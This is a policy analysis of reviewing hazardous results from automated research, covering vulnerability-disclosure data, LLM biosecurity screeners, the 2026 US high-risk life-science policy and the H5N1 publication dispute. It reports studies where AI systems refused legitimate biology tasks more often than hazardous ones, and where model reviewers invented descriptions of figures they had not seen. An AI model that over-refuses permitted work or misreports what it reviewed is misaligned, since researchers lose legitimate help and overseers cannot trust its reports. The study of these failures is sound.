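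Outsiders have questioned the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Garrity (2026) gives the most thorough criticism in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He works for VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about software flaws, and examined the records about five months into the project. Fewer than 10 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but its public ledger listed 202. The ledger also had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones, so Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of the reviewed findings were real.

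Part of that last disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it (*About this dashboard*, 2026). But Garrity seems to have been right about the duplicates. In November Anthropic reported that many of its findings were duplicates and removed them, which lowered three of its totals. Duplicates in the earlier totals would also have made the share of patched flaws look too low. None of these corrections changes the main result, that reports arrived much faster than patches.

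Garrity found that the queue also wasted the time people spent reviewing and reporting eighteen flaws, because those flaws already had patches before Anthropic reported them.

### Growth in published flaws

The increase goes well beyond one company. The number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), reported by Greig (2026) in the Record article *Google*. The group attributes part of the change to AI. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

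According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), some of this growth comes from old flaws that cataloguing organisations have been adding to their records. The article describes people as the bottleneck, because analysts can't verify and fix flaws as quickly as AI can find them. It notes that drops in the published count often happen because the people who process flaws are on holiday or ill.

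Other evidence suggests that people can cope. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Google fixed 433 in a Chrome update, up from 11. Google's own staff found 401 of the 433. These companies employ engineers and control their own code, and many use AI tools to search it. Volunteer maintainers who receive reports from strangers have far fewer resources.

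This suggests that a well-funded laboratory could check its automated research system's results far faster than an outside panel could. But the laboratory has an interest in publishing, so its review would be less independent.

Most published flaws don't lead to attacks. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports, using Google's data, that attackers had exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed so far in 2026. The number of high-risk flaws did rise, from 131 a month to 350. Greig reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025, whereas Business Standard had found no increase in the US government's list by late July. By either count, attackers use a tiny share of all flaws, and defenders who could identify those in advance would have a manageable job. Much therefore depends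 on how well software can sort findings.

### How reliable automated screening is

Project Glasswing also offers some evidence about sorting flaws by severity. Claude rates each flaw it finds, and maintainers later rate some of the same flaws. Among the flaws rated by both, Garrity found that Claude had called 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers had done so for 51.3 percent. Reviewers can't decide where to start from ratings that put about nine in ten flaws in the top categories.

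The bioRxiv study tested consistency, which is a lower standard than accuracy. Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times on the same papers and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule is to rely on scores only if alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw tentative conclusions only if it is at least 0.67. GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, depending on the criterion, and reached 0.67 on only eight of the 17 criteria. It was lowest for whether an abstract revealed ways to make or obtain a dangerous agent, which a reviewer would particularly want to know.

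Scores varied even more between models. When gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, scored the same 1,000 papers, its average was 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's 1.162. A rule such as "flag anything that scores 3 or more" would therefore probably produce a very different review queue if a laboratory switched models.

Language models can evidently separate papers about dangerous pathogens from everything else. Random papers that the keyword filter had rejected averaged 0.020, and random papers from arXiv, where most of the work is in physics, mathematics and computing, averaged 0.001. The models are much less dependable at deciding which of the pathogen papers matter. Sharma and colleagues also describe several of the criteria differently in different parts of the paper, so it is hard to know exactly what some of the agreement figures measure. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer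 models may be more consistent.

Human experts are not very consistent. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real student projects each, and 8 to 11 reviewers rated each project. On some projects, their risk ratings covered four of the five possible levels. They also disagreed about what the teams should do in response. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 percent.

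Those reviewers worked alone, and a committee that discussed a project might judge more consistently. But Greene and colleagues point out that if individuals vary this much, committees at two institutions could easily reach different decisions about similar work. The variation also makes automated screening hard to evaluate, because a program that matched one expert perfectly might disagree badly with the next.

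*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) has the same difficulty in a neighbouring field. It compared language models with specialists appraising 24 papers on microbes and cancer. The specialists' agreement with one another on the multiple-choice questions was only 0.34, though with three raters a single odd answer could lower that figure considerably. The study tested whether adding a model's answers to the group made agreement significantly worse. That is a sensible test when no answer key exists, but a model can pass it and still share the specialists' mistakes.

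Other recent tests compare models with labels that experts wrote in advance, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *SciHazard* (2026), a committee of three language models used a written scale to rate how hazardous scientific questions were. Its rating matched the experts' exactly in 91.38 percent of cases, and agreement was 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This suggests that models can apply clear definitions consistently. But the models were rating questions that people might ask, and a reader can usually tell what someone wants from a question but not from a table of unexpected measurements.

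*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to the real problem. Fourteen specialists wrote 46 tasks that concealed a biological hazard, usually in an attached data file, and 61 legitimate tasks based on published research. The legitimate tasks often contained alarming words. One was a request for help designing something that would bind to a toxin, as a person developing an antivenom might want. The team ran each of 16 combinations of AI model and supporting software on every task three times.

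The systems refused between 7 and 74 percent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones, depending on the combination. Nearly all of them refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that the AI companies run before the model starts to reason, and Wintermute and colleagues think these filters reacted mainly to the wording of a request. A legitimate request could be blocked because it contained a worrying word, and a hazard in a data file could go unnoticed.

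Refusing a task is different from reviewing a finding, so the team also asked the systems to judge whether each task was acceptable. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 percent when they were simply given the task. The improvement is small, and company filters blocked so many requests that few of the models' own judgements were left to measure. Still, the improvement is consistent with the idea that a model is more likely to find a hidden hazard if it can analyse the data.

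Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in *BioTIER*, using 542 prompts chosen by experts. Some models freely gave out high-risk information, and others refused harmless science. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that models reviewing whole papers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown. If such a model screened papers for dual-use risk, it could also make up a reason to think a result is safe.

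Together, these tests support using current models to sort clearly written cases by clearly written rules. They give little reason to expect a model to reliably notice unexpected hazards in raw results, which is where automated research most needs help. None of the tests measured how well software screens an automated laboratory's findings.

### Ten hazards in 100,000 outputs

Even a much better screener would raise many false alarms, because dangerous findings are likely to be rare. Suppose that automated systems produce 100,000 outputs in a year, that 10 of them are hazardous, and that a screener catches 95 percent of the hazards and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless outputs. These numbers are invented, and they assume a more accurate screener than the tests above would justify.

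The screener finds 9 or 10 of the hazards. It also flags 2 percent of the 99,990 harmless outputs, or about 2,000, so only about one flagged output in 211 is dangerous. If a specialist could dismiss a false alarm in an hour, checking the list would take one person roughly a year. If every flagged output went to a panel for 90 days, the panel would have about 495 cases open at once.

The rarity of hazards matters as much as the quality of the screening software. If 0.23 percent of outputs were hazardous, which is the share of published software flaws that attackers have used, the same screener would flag about 2,200 outputs, of which about 218 would be real hazards. About one alarm in ten would be correct, so reviewers would have good reason to take each one seriously. If only one in 211 were correct, they could go months without seeing a real hazard and might start dismissing alarms out of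 habit.

A second filter, applied only to the flagged outputs, could shorten the list. If it kept 90 percent of the real hazards and 10 percent of the false alarms, about 200 false alarms and 8 or 9 hazards would remain. Roughly one case in 24 would be real, and a small panel could read them all. The second filter would miss about one hazard, in addition to any that the first filter missed.

Two-stage filtering works only if the filters make different mistakes. If both react to the name of a pathogen, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms, and both will miss a hazard described in plain language. Wintermute and colleagues found signs of this across companies. Systems that refused more legitimate tasks also refused more hazardous ones, apparently because of how the tasks were worded. A better second stage would use different evidence. For example, the first filter could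 check the text of a result and the second could analyse the measurements behind it, which takes longer but is feasible for 2,000 cases.

Software could also rank cases without deciding any of them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that institutional biosafety committees use simple screening tools to choose which submissions experts read first. A mistake in the ranking then only delays a case, provided that the committee eventually reads every submission, which it would never do if the backlog kept growing.

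### Hazards that no list contains

The keyword stage of the bioRxiv study removed more than 95 percent of the preprints, and a second filter could not recover any hazards among them. The published keyword list consists mainly of known pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons, and does not include mousepox. The keyword stage might therefore have removed a preprint describing a new version of the pest-control accident, unless its abstract mentioned a listed agent.

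Sharma and colleagues checked 500 of the rejected preprints and found almost nothing of concern, which is reassuring about common hazards but not rare ones. If one rejected paper in 10,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 500 would have only about a 5 percent chance of including any. The check also relied on language models, which could have missed an unfamiliar danger for the same reason the keywords did.

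One remedy is to have people read a random sample of what the software passes as safe. This takes a lot of reviewers' time, because they find nothing in most of what they read, and it would still miss most of the rare cases. But it would reveal a whole category of hazard that the software was overlooking, if that category was common enough to appear in the sample.

### The list as a guide to hazards

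Successful screening creates a security risk, because a list of the most dangerous findings is useful to anyone who wants to cause harm. In the invented example, a person who stole all 100,000 outputs would find one hazard in every 10,000. A person who stole only the outputs flagged by the first filter would find one in every 211, and after the second filter, about one in 24. The filters would save a thief as much searching as they save the panel, and better filters would make the stolen list more useful.

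Sharma and colleagues announced that they were releasing their prompts, scoring rules and annotated dataset so that others could check the work. Every preprint in the dataset was already public, but the scores show which ones look most worrying. Wintermute and colleagues instead published two example tasks and kept the full set under restricted access. Restricting access seems wiser for anything that ranks real findings by danger, even though it makes the screener harder for outsiders to test.

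Anthropic uses a method that could reduce this conflict. For each software flaw in its ledger, it publishes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can repeat the computation to confirm that it hasn't changed. A biosecurity panel could publish dated hashes of the results it was holding, so that outsiders would know how many cases were waiting and for how long without learning what they contained. Outsiders could check the contents only if the panel released them, and it might never release some biological findings.

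### A trial of review at higher volume

A useful trial would mix ordinary results from automated laboratories with planted cases. Specialists would write these to look like hazardous findings but leave out anything usable, much as Wintermute and colleagues did. In many of them, the only sign of danger should be in the data. Some should also involve kinds of hazard that are not on any of the screening software's lists.

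Several panels would then review the same material without knowing which cases were planted. Some would work unaided and others with screening software, first at today's volume and then at ten times that. The organisers would record how many planted hazards each panel caught, how many harmless results it held, how long decisions took, and whether panels agreed. They would also need specialists to read a random sample of the results the software passed.

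The trial would have to be fairly large. If a panel caught 95 of 100 planted hazards, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2 percent to within about 0.3 percentage points would take more than 8,000 ordinary results. That is a lot for people to read, but robotic laboratories could produce that many from harmless projects within weeks.

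If the assisted panels still caught about nine in ten hazards at the higher volume, and their backlog stayed level, the case for extending existing review would be much stronger. If they caught the listed hazards but missed most of the unlisted ones, software could handle the routine cases, but limits on experiments and materials would have to protect against the unlisted hazards. If the backlog grew, review would need more people or a higher threshold, and the results at each threshold would show how many hazards raising it would let through.

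The unlisted hazards would be the hardest part to design, because specialists can plant only dangers they can imagine. Real past accidents are poor substitutes. Accounts of the mousepox experiment are almost certainly in the training data of current language models, so a model might flag a disguised version only because it had memorized the case.

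## Why review of research proposals misses results nobody planned

Reading a plan once takes far less work than reading thousands of results, and it can stop a dangerous experiment before anyone runs it. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 therefore puts most of its checks at the start of a project. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to judging research by its possible consequences. Judging a plan by its consequences works only if someone can foresee them, though the approach should otherwise suit automated research, because nobody could list everything a machine might make.

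### From attestation to award

Suppose a university group wants federal money for a pest-control project in which software proposes changes to a mouse virus and robots test them. The principal investigator (the scientist who leads the project) first attests that the work is DGOF, "potential DGOF" or neither, and a university official certifies the application under penalty of law.

Potential DGOF is work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven listed outcomes and could seriously harm society. If the investigator thinks the project may fall into either class, they write an initial risk-benefit analysis with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences. If the funding agency is interested, they also write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which must explain how the group will change its experiments to avoid DGOF.

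The assessment and plan then go to a single federal review body for all agencies. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days in an expedited review for an emergency or a matter of national security. After an award, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the group is following its plan.

If the investigator attests that the project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, and the agency agrees, the project skips these steps. The federal body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of these attestations each year. The risk of an audit gives investigators some reason to be honest, especially as they can lose their funding.

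Audits don't help much with hazardous results that nobody sought. The attestation was probably honest and correct given what was known at the time, so auditors could check every attestation against its plan and still find nothing wrong.

### Whether the review body exists yet

The federal review body was due by 18 October 2026, 90 days after the date on the policy. The policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue oversight guidance to research institutions, but another passage allows them 180 days, until 16 January 2027, for their own implementation guidance. NIH said in July that it expected to meet the November deadline.

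By mid-November there was no clear public sign of either the body or the guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy as a future change and told institutions to keep watching for guidance. A summary published the next day by the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the policy without mentioning a working review body or any guidance. Both sources are indirect evidence and could have missed a quiet announcement. But research that agencies had already identified as potential DGOF was still on hold, and nobody outside government had seen the new body handle a case, so any judgement about how it would treat an automated project has to rest on the policy's wording.

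The U.S. Government calls the policy "a single, clear standard", but Reardon reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear its vague wording will complicate the rules. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends that agencies define objective criteria for DGOF, which could help both experts and AI systems review research. Such criteria would probably make two committees more likely to agree about the same plan, but they wouldn't add any information to it.

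### How the definition treats surprises

The policy defines DGOF as research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. A project could therefore become DGOF because of what it found, even if nobody wanted the result and no reviewer predicted it. The policy addresses this possibility with penalties for failing to "recognize and report unanticipated" DGOF.

Investigators have to keep evaluating their work after the award. If a project that the federal body never reviewed begins to look like potential DGOF, the investigator should halt it, analyse the risk with the committee and tell the agency. If the project may be actual DGOF, the investigator must halt it at once and notify the committee, a designated university contact and the agency within 24 hours. This is a form of results-stage review that covers projects everyone had considered safe.

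The policy is weak because it relies on somebody recognising the result. It is unclear whether the 24 hours begin when a robot records a measurement or when a person understands it. A system that runs 250 experiments a day could build on a dangerous result for weeks before anyone looked at it properly. The policy also gives institutions little guidance on what to do with the data after a halt, beyond an instruction to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety and security of research.

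Another difficulty is how likely an outcome must be before anyone has to act. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes experiments where they would consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely. This exclusion affects, for example, which institutions must set up a committee and when an investigator must halt a project that the federal body never reviewed. The policy defines "potential DGOF" separately and more loosely, as research that "could potentially result in" a listed outcome, so a cautious reviewer could apply that label to remote possibilities too.

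Even the looser wording doesn't help if nobody has thought of the outcome. A surprise is usually something that experts would have called highly unlikely or never thought of. Huxiu reports that scientists already find it hard to judge in advance whether an experiment would break the rules, and they are mostly thinking about experiments that people designed.

The exclusion also works badly for large numbers of experiments. Suppose experts put the chance of a dangerous outcome at 1 in 10,000 for each experiment, which they could fairly call highly unlikely. If a system runs 30,000 such experiments and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous outcome is

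1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 95 percent.

With a one-in-a-million chance for each experiment, every experiment would pass the test, but the project as a whole would have a chance of about 3 percent and fail badly. Both figures are invented, and experiments in one search tend to resemble each other, so dangerous results would probably be concentrated in a few projects. Still, the calculation suggests that agencies could easily improve their guidance by stating that investigators must judge likelihood over the whole automated project.

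### What a plan for an automated search contains

A conventional research plan describes the main experiments. A plan for an automated search mostly specifies an objective, which is the quantity the system tries to raise or lower, and a search space, which is the set of candidates it may try. A reviewer can read both before the work starts, but the danger posed by the best-scoring candidate is a separate property, which the score may leave out and which perhaps nobody has measured.

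A one-page description can cover an enormous search space. A hypothetical system that mixes 20 ingredients, each at any of five concentrations, could make 5^20, or about 95 trillion, recipes. A project of 36,000 tests, the size of the Ginkgo work, would try fewer than four in every 10 billion. The plan would name all 20 ingredients, but nobody could predict which recipes the system would be testing by the fourth round, because each batch depends on the results of the one before.

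A reviewer doesn't always need to predict what the system will find. If nothing in the search space *X* is dangerous, the system can't find a hazard there, whatever its objective. The Ginkgo project was close to this case because its ingredients were fairly ordinary, so a reviewer could have expected safe results without predicting that nicotinamide would succeed. But if the search space consists of changes to a virus's genes, most changes might do nothing while a few make the virus much more dangerous.

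The objective can also steer an automated search towards danger, because the search keeps moving towards whatever scores well. If the pest-control system scored viruses by how far they reduced a mouse population, it would tend to favour lethal ones, and a reviewer could see that from the objective alone. If it scored them by how many mice became infertile, the plan would look safer, but a virus could still become more lethal as a side effect. The system might not detect this, because it can only respond to what the laboratory measures.

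NIH does not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas, according to Harvard Medical School. So a person should still be writing the plan that reviewers read, even when software will choose most of the experiments.

### A drug search with its safety penalty reversed

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes the best-known demonstration of how much depends on the objective. Software at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted usefulness as a medicine and penalizing predicted toxicity. For a Swiss conference on new technologies and weapons, the team reversed the penalty so that the software would look for toxic molecules.

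In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 candidates that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted to be highly toxic. The team made none of them, so nobody knows how many would really be poisonous or how many a chemist could produce.

The team reversed the penalty on purpose, so the exercise shows how easy such a search is, but not how often one would happen by accident. It also shows a limit of judging a project once, from its plan. The ordinary drug project could have found the dangerous molecules all along, and only the penalty kept the search away from them. A reviewer of the original plan would have seen medical research with a sensible safety feature and been right to approve it. Reversing the penalty was a small change that could be made long after the review.

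The same thing could conceivably happen by accident. A programmer might get the sign of the penalty wrong, or the software might badly underestimate the toxicity of an unfamiliar kind of molecule. A drug company would probably discover the error when it tested the candidates, but by then it would already have a list of toxic molecules.

The July 2026 policy would not have stopped the exercise. It covers microorganisms, other infectious material and toxins of biological origin, so most synthetic poisons are outside it. The work was also entirely computational.

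### The exclusion of purely computational work

The policy does not prohibit research done entirely on a computer, even if its purpose is to design new forms of biological agents. The rules on DGOF and potential DGOF apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on such a design.

The exception is work that involves an "entity of concern", which broadly means research in a country on a government list, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. Two groups could therefore run the same program on the same data, and the government could fund one but not the other. This distinction has nothing to do with how dangerous the results are, though it may make sense as a way to keep American money from hostile governments.

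Drawing the line at making something is reasonable, because many designs may never work and reviewing every modelling project would take up time that committees need for physical experiments. But Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete virus genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Such viruses infect bacteria, not people. The policy would let a group use AI to design genomes for a virus that does infect people, but the group would have to assess the project before proposing to build any of them.

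That assessment depends on somebody knowing that the design might be dangerous. When one laboratory designs and builds, its proposal includes plans to make something, so the policy applies from the start. But if a software company designs a protein or a virus and sells the design to a laboratory, the laboratory may receive little more than a sequence and a score, and would have to judge the danger without seeing the search that produced the design. Splitting the work between organisations could therefore weaken the check even if nobody was trying to avoid it.

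The policy is also inconsistent about information hazards. It counts them among serious consequences, but its definition of DGOF begins with "research with a biological agent", and a computer file probably isn't one. It is therefore unclear whether a scientist whose program unexpectedly produced an alarming design would have to halt the work or tell anyone.

The White House plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, which Wain-Hobson takes as evidence that officials are paying close attention to the subject. But the policy only assigns the group to monitor, and does not mention any power to stop a project. In a *Nature* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that dual-use policies reflect the risks from AI, while acknowledging the benefits of genetically modifying viruses.

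### No documented accident so far

There appears to be no public record of an automated research system producing a dangerous biological or chemical result that nobody involved was looking for. The toxic molecules were generated deliberately, the surprise in the Ginkgo project was harmless, and the mousepox accident happened in an ordinary laboratory.

The lack of publicly known dangerous surprises is only weak evidence that the problem is small today, because the best-documented automated laboratories have worked on things like protein production, DNA synthesis and new materials, where such surprises were unlikely. A company that had one might also keep it secret, for good or bad reasons.

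### The case for judging research by its plan

Defenders of proposal-stage review can fairly say that most dangerous work is foreseeable. A group that makes a virus more dangerous has usually had to start with an existing one, which it will name in its plan. The experiments behind the long dispute over H5N1 bird flu were designed to make the virus spread between mammals, so any competent reviewer could have seen the risk. Wain-Hobson lists these experiments among those the policy now prohibits. Stopping such a project at the proposal stage is also better than finding the result later, because the dangerous virus is never made.

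The new policy strengthens this defence in one respect. It covers biological agents in general, so a plan to alter a mouse virus could need review even though the virus does not infect people. Wain-Hobson also welcomes the policy's case-by-case review of doubtful projects.

Even the mousepox result may have been foreseeable. The immunologists Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued this in a 2001 letter to the *Journal of Virology*, *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*. If they were right, reviewers who knew the earlier research could have warned of the danger after reading the research plan. But the team that did the experiment knew the field well and was still surprised, and warnings in earlier papers are much easier to spot once the result is known.

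The defence of proposal review seems right about most of the serious danger at present, because people still usually choose the materials in advance and a reviewer can see whether a project involves a pathogen. The defence becomes less convincing as systems choose more for themselves. Wain-Hobson approves of making the investigator responsible, but the investigator on an automated project may know much less about each experiment than one who designed them all. It is therefore sensible to keep reviewing proposals but require more information in them.

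### Reviewing objectives and search spaces

A proposal for automated research could state exactly what the system will maximise, what it will be penalised for, what it may change, and what the laboratory will measure. Reviewers could then look for the most harmful result the system could reach, even if nobody intends to find it. They could also ask what would happen if a safety penalty failed. For the drug project, they would have found that the search could then reach known chemical weapons, which is a good reason to restrict who can edit the scoring.

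Proposal review works best when the search space is closed. A committee can approve a fixed list of safe ingredients with some confidence, and then it hardly matters which recipes the system tries. Review works less well for a system such as AutoDNA, whose agents were free to find variables that nobody had listed. An applicant could at least list the organisms, materials and instruments that such a system must not use without another review.

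The reviewers would also need different skills. The policy lists many fields of expertise for the federal body, including microbiology, law enforcement and cybersecurity. AI is not on the list, though the body can add other fields. The institutional committee is only required to have members who know the life sciences. Each group should have at least one member who can read an objective function and tell whether it matches the description in the proposal.

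### Stop conditions written in advance

A stop condition halts the system until a person has looked at the result, using the same kind of trigger as results-stage review. This fits the policy's duty to halt and notify, but setting the threshold is the hard part.

Suppose a laboratory measures one warning sign, such as how quickly a virus grows, in each of 250 experiments a day. If the measurement errors follow a normal curve and nothing dangerous is happening, the number of false alarms depends on how far above the usual value the threshold is:

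| Threshold above the usual value | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | About one every three days |
| 4 standard deviations | About three a year |
| 5 standard deviations | About one in 38 years |

Staff would probably soon turn off an alarm that halted the laboratory every three days. Three halts a year seem tolerable, but the higher threshold needed to achieve this also misses more real anomalies. With the threshold at four standard deviations, a virus whose true growth rate was exactly that far above normal would set off the alarm only half the time. Measuring the same sample again before halting would remove many false alarms without anyone having to repeat a dangerous experiment. Real equipment produces extreme errors more often than a normal curve predicts, so laboratories would need to set thresholds from their own data.

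A threshold helps only if the laboratory is measuring the right thing. Ginkgo's brightness readings, for example, would not have detected a poisonous mixture. A system that works with living agents should therefore measure a few signs of danger, even when they are unrelated to its objective. This adds cost to every experiment, so it is only worth requiring where the search space contains something that could plausibly become dangerous.

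Under the current policy, stop conditions would probably go into the risk mitigation plan, but only projects classed as possible or potential DGOF need that plan, and a surprise is most likely to come from a project that everyone thought was safe. A separate NIH draft of August 2026 might fill this gap. As Harvard Medical School describes it, the draft would replace the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA, extend its biosafety oversight to more kinds of work with biohazards, and match the level of review to the risk. NIH could add a short stop-condition form for automated projects, although the draft was still under consideration in November.

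### Reviewing a project again as it changes

The policy's yearly check is too infrequent for automated work. A system running 250 experiments a day would complete about 91,000 between checks. Reviewing after a fixed number of experiments would be better, but reviewing whenever something important changes makes more sense. The Ginkgo team gave GPT-5 new tools and ingredients between rounds, and in a project on viruses either change could justify another review.

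The policy already requires investigators to tell the agency if a project's aims, institutions or key personnel change. It defines key personnel as individuals who contribute substantively to developing or carrying out the science. Investigators might therefore have to report adding a postdoctoral researcher, but apparently not replacing the AI model that designs every experiment with a much more capable one. Agencies could correct this in their guidance by requiring investigators to report a new model, objective or search space.

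Most of these repeat reviews would have to be local and quick. A 90-day federal review between rounds would add 450 days to the six-round project that Ginkgo and OpenAI finished in six months. An institutional committee could handle routine changes within a few days and send only the serious ones to the federal body.

### Evidence that would show whether plans are enough

The policy could produce useful evidence if agencies kept proper records. They will receive the notices that investigators send when they halt research, and they could count how many came from projects with negative attestations. The case for relying on plans would be much stronger if almost all the dangerous results came from projects that reviewers had already flagged, and much weaker if half came from projects that everyone had called safe. The policy requires the federal body to report publicly each year on its recommendations,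 but it does not clearly require anyone to publish the number of halts.

A low count could also mean that investigators were failing to notice hazards. Auditors could check by examining both the plans and the results of some projects with negative attestations. If they examined 300 such projects, chosen at random, and found no missed hazards, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of these projects had one, assuming they would recognise a hazard when they saw it. This would be reassuring about a typical project, but a sample of that size could still miss very rare disasters.

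A cheaper test would need no dangerous material. Reviewers could read the plans of harmless automated projects still running and record what they expected the systems to find, with a probability for each outcome. When the projects finished, the organisers would compare those forecasts with the main results. The test should include some systems with fixed lists of ingredients and others that can choose their own materials and questions.

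If reviewers anticipated most of the important results in both groups, people who worry about unplanned findings would have less reason to demand more than a good proposal. If reviewers did well only with systems that work from fixed lists, agencies could reserve stop conditions and repeated reviews for more open-ended systems. Harmless surprises may be easier or harder to predict than dangerous ones, so a government laboratory might later repeat the test with mildly hazardous organisms under containment.

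## What journals and preprint servers can stop

If nothing in a research plan suggests danger, a journal editor may be the first outsider to see a hazardous result. By then the experiment is over, several people have the data, and the authors want credit. Governments have rarely tried to control publication this late. The best-known attempt concerned two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012.

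### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 rarely infected people and hardly ever passed between them, but *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) reported 357 deaths among 604 confirmed cases. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded research into whether the virus could change to spread more easily. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each produced a version that passed through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*, a British one, so no single government had control over both the research and its publication.

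Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, weeks before the security review started. He called the result "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and the press covered it heavily. On 12 October, eight members of the US advisory board NSABB began to receive packages containing the two manuscripts, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy them after review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

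In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had never made such a recommendation before and had no legal power to enforce it. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors agreed to consider it on the condition that there was a way to give the full results to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. The U.S. Government began trying to create one.

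In January 2012 the lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February participants at a WHO meeting recommended publishing both papers in full. When NSABB met again at the end of March to read revised versions, the U.S. Government still had no secure way to share the details.

This time the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States appeared to censor useful information. One of the researchers had explained that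 the virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could still help someone cause harm soon, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of it. The board later acknowledged that such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

Export law gave the board another reason to change its mind. American controls on sending sensitive technology abroad normally exempt basic research, but only if the researchers share their results openly. The two groups would have lost the exemption if they had agreed to restrict access. WRVO (2012), a public radio station, called this one big reason the board recommended publishing everything.

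### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials decided that sending the paper to *Science* would count as exporting dual-use technology from the European Union. They saw an export licence as the only tool they had, according to a presentation from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, calls this the first time any European government had required an export permit for a journal manuscript.

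The EU regulation exempted "basic scientific research", and Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported a ministry spokeswoman's warning that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He applied for a licence under protest, and CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that he had received one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

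Fouchier's employer then went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, which meant that similar Dutch studies would need a licence too. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence, so the lower court should not have taken the case. The Dutch courts therefore left open whether a government may treat a scientific paper as an export.

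### Why control came too late

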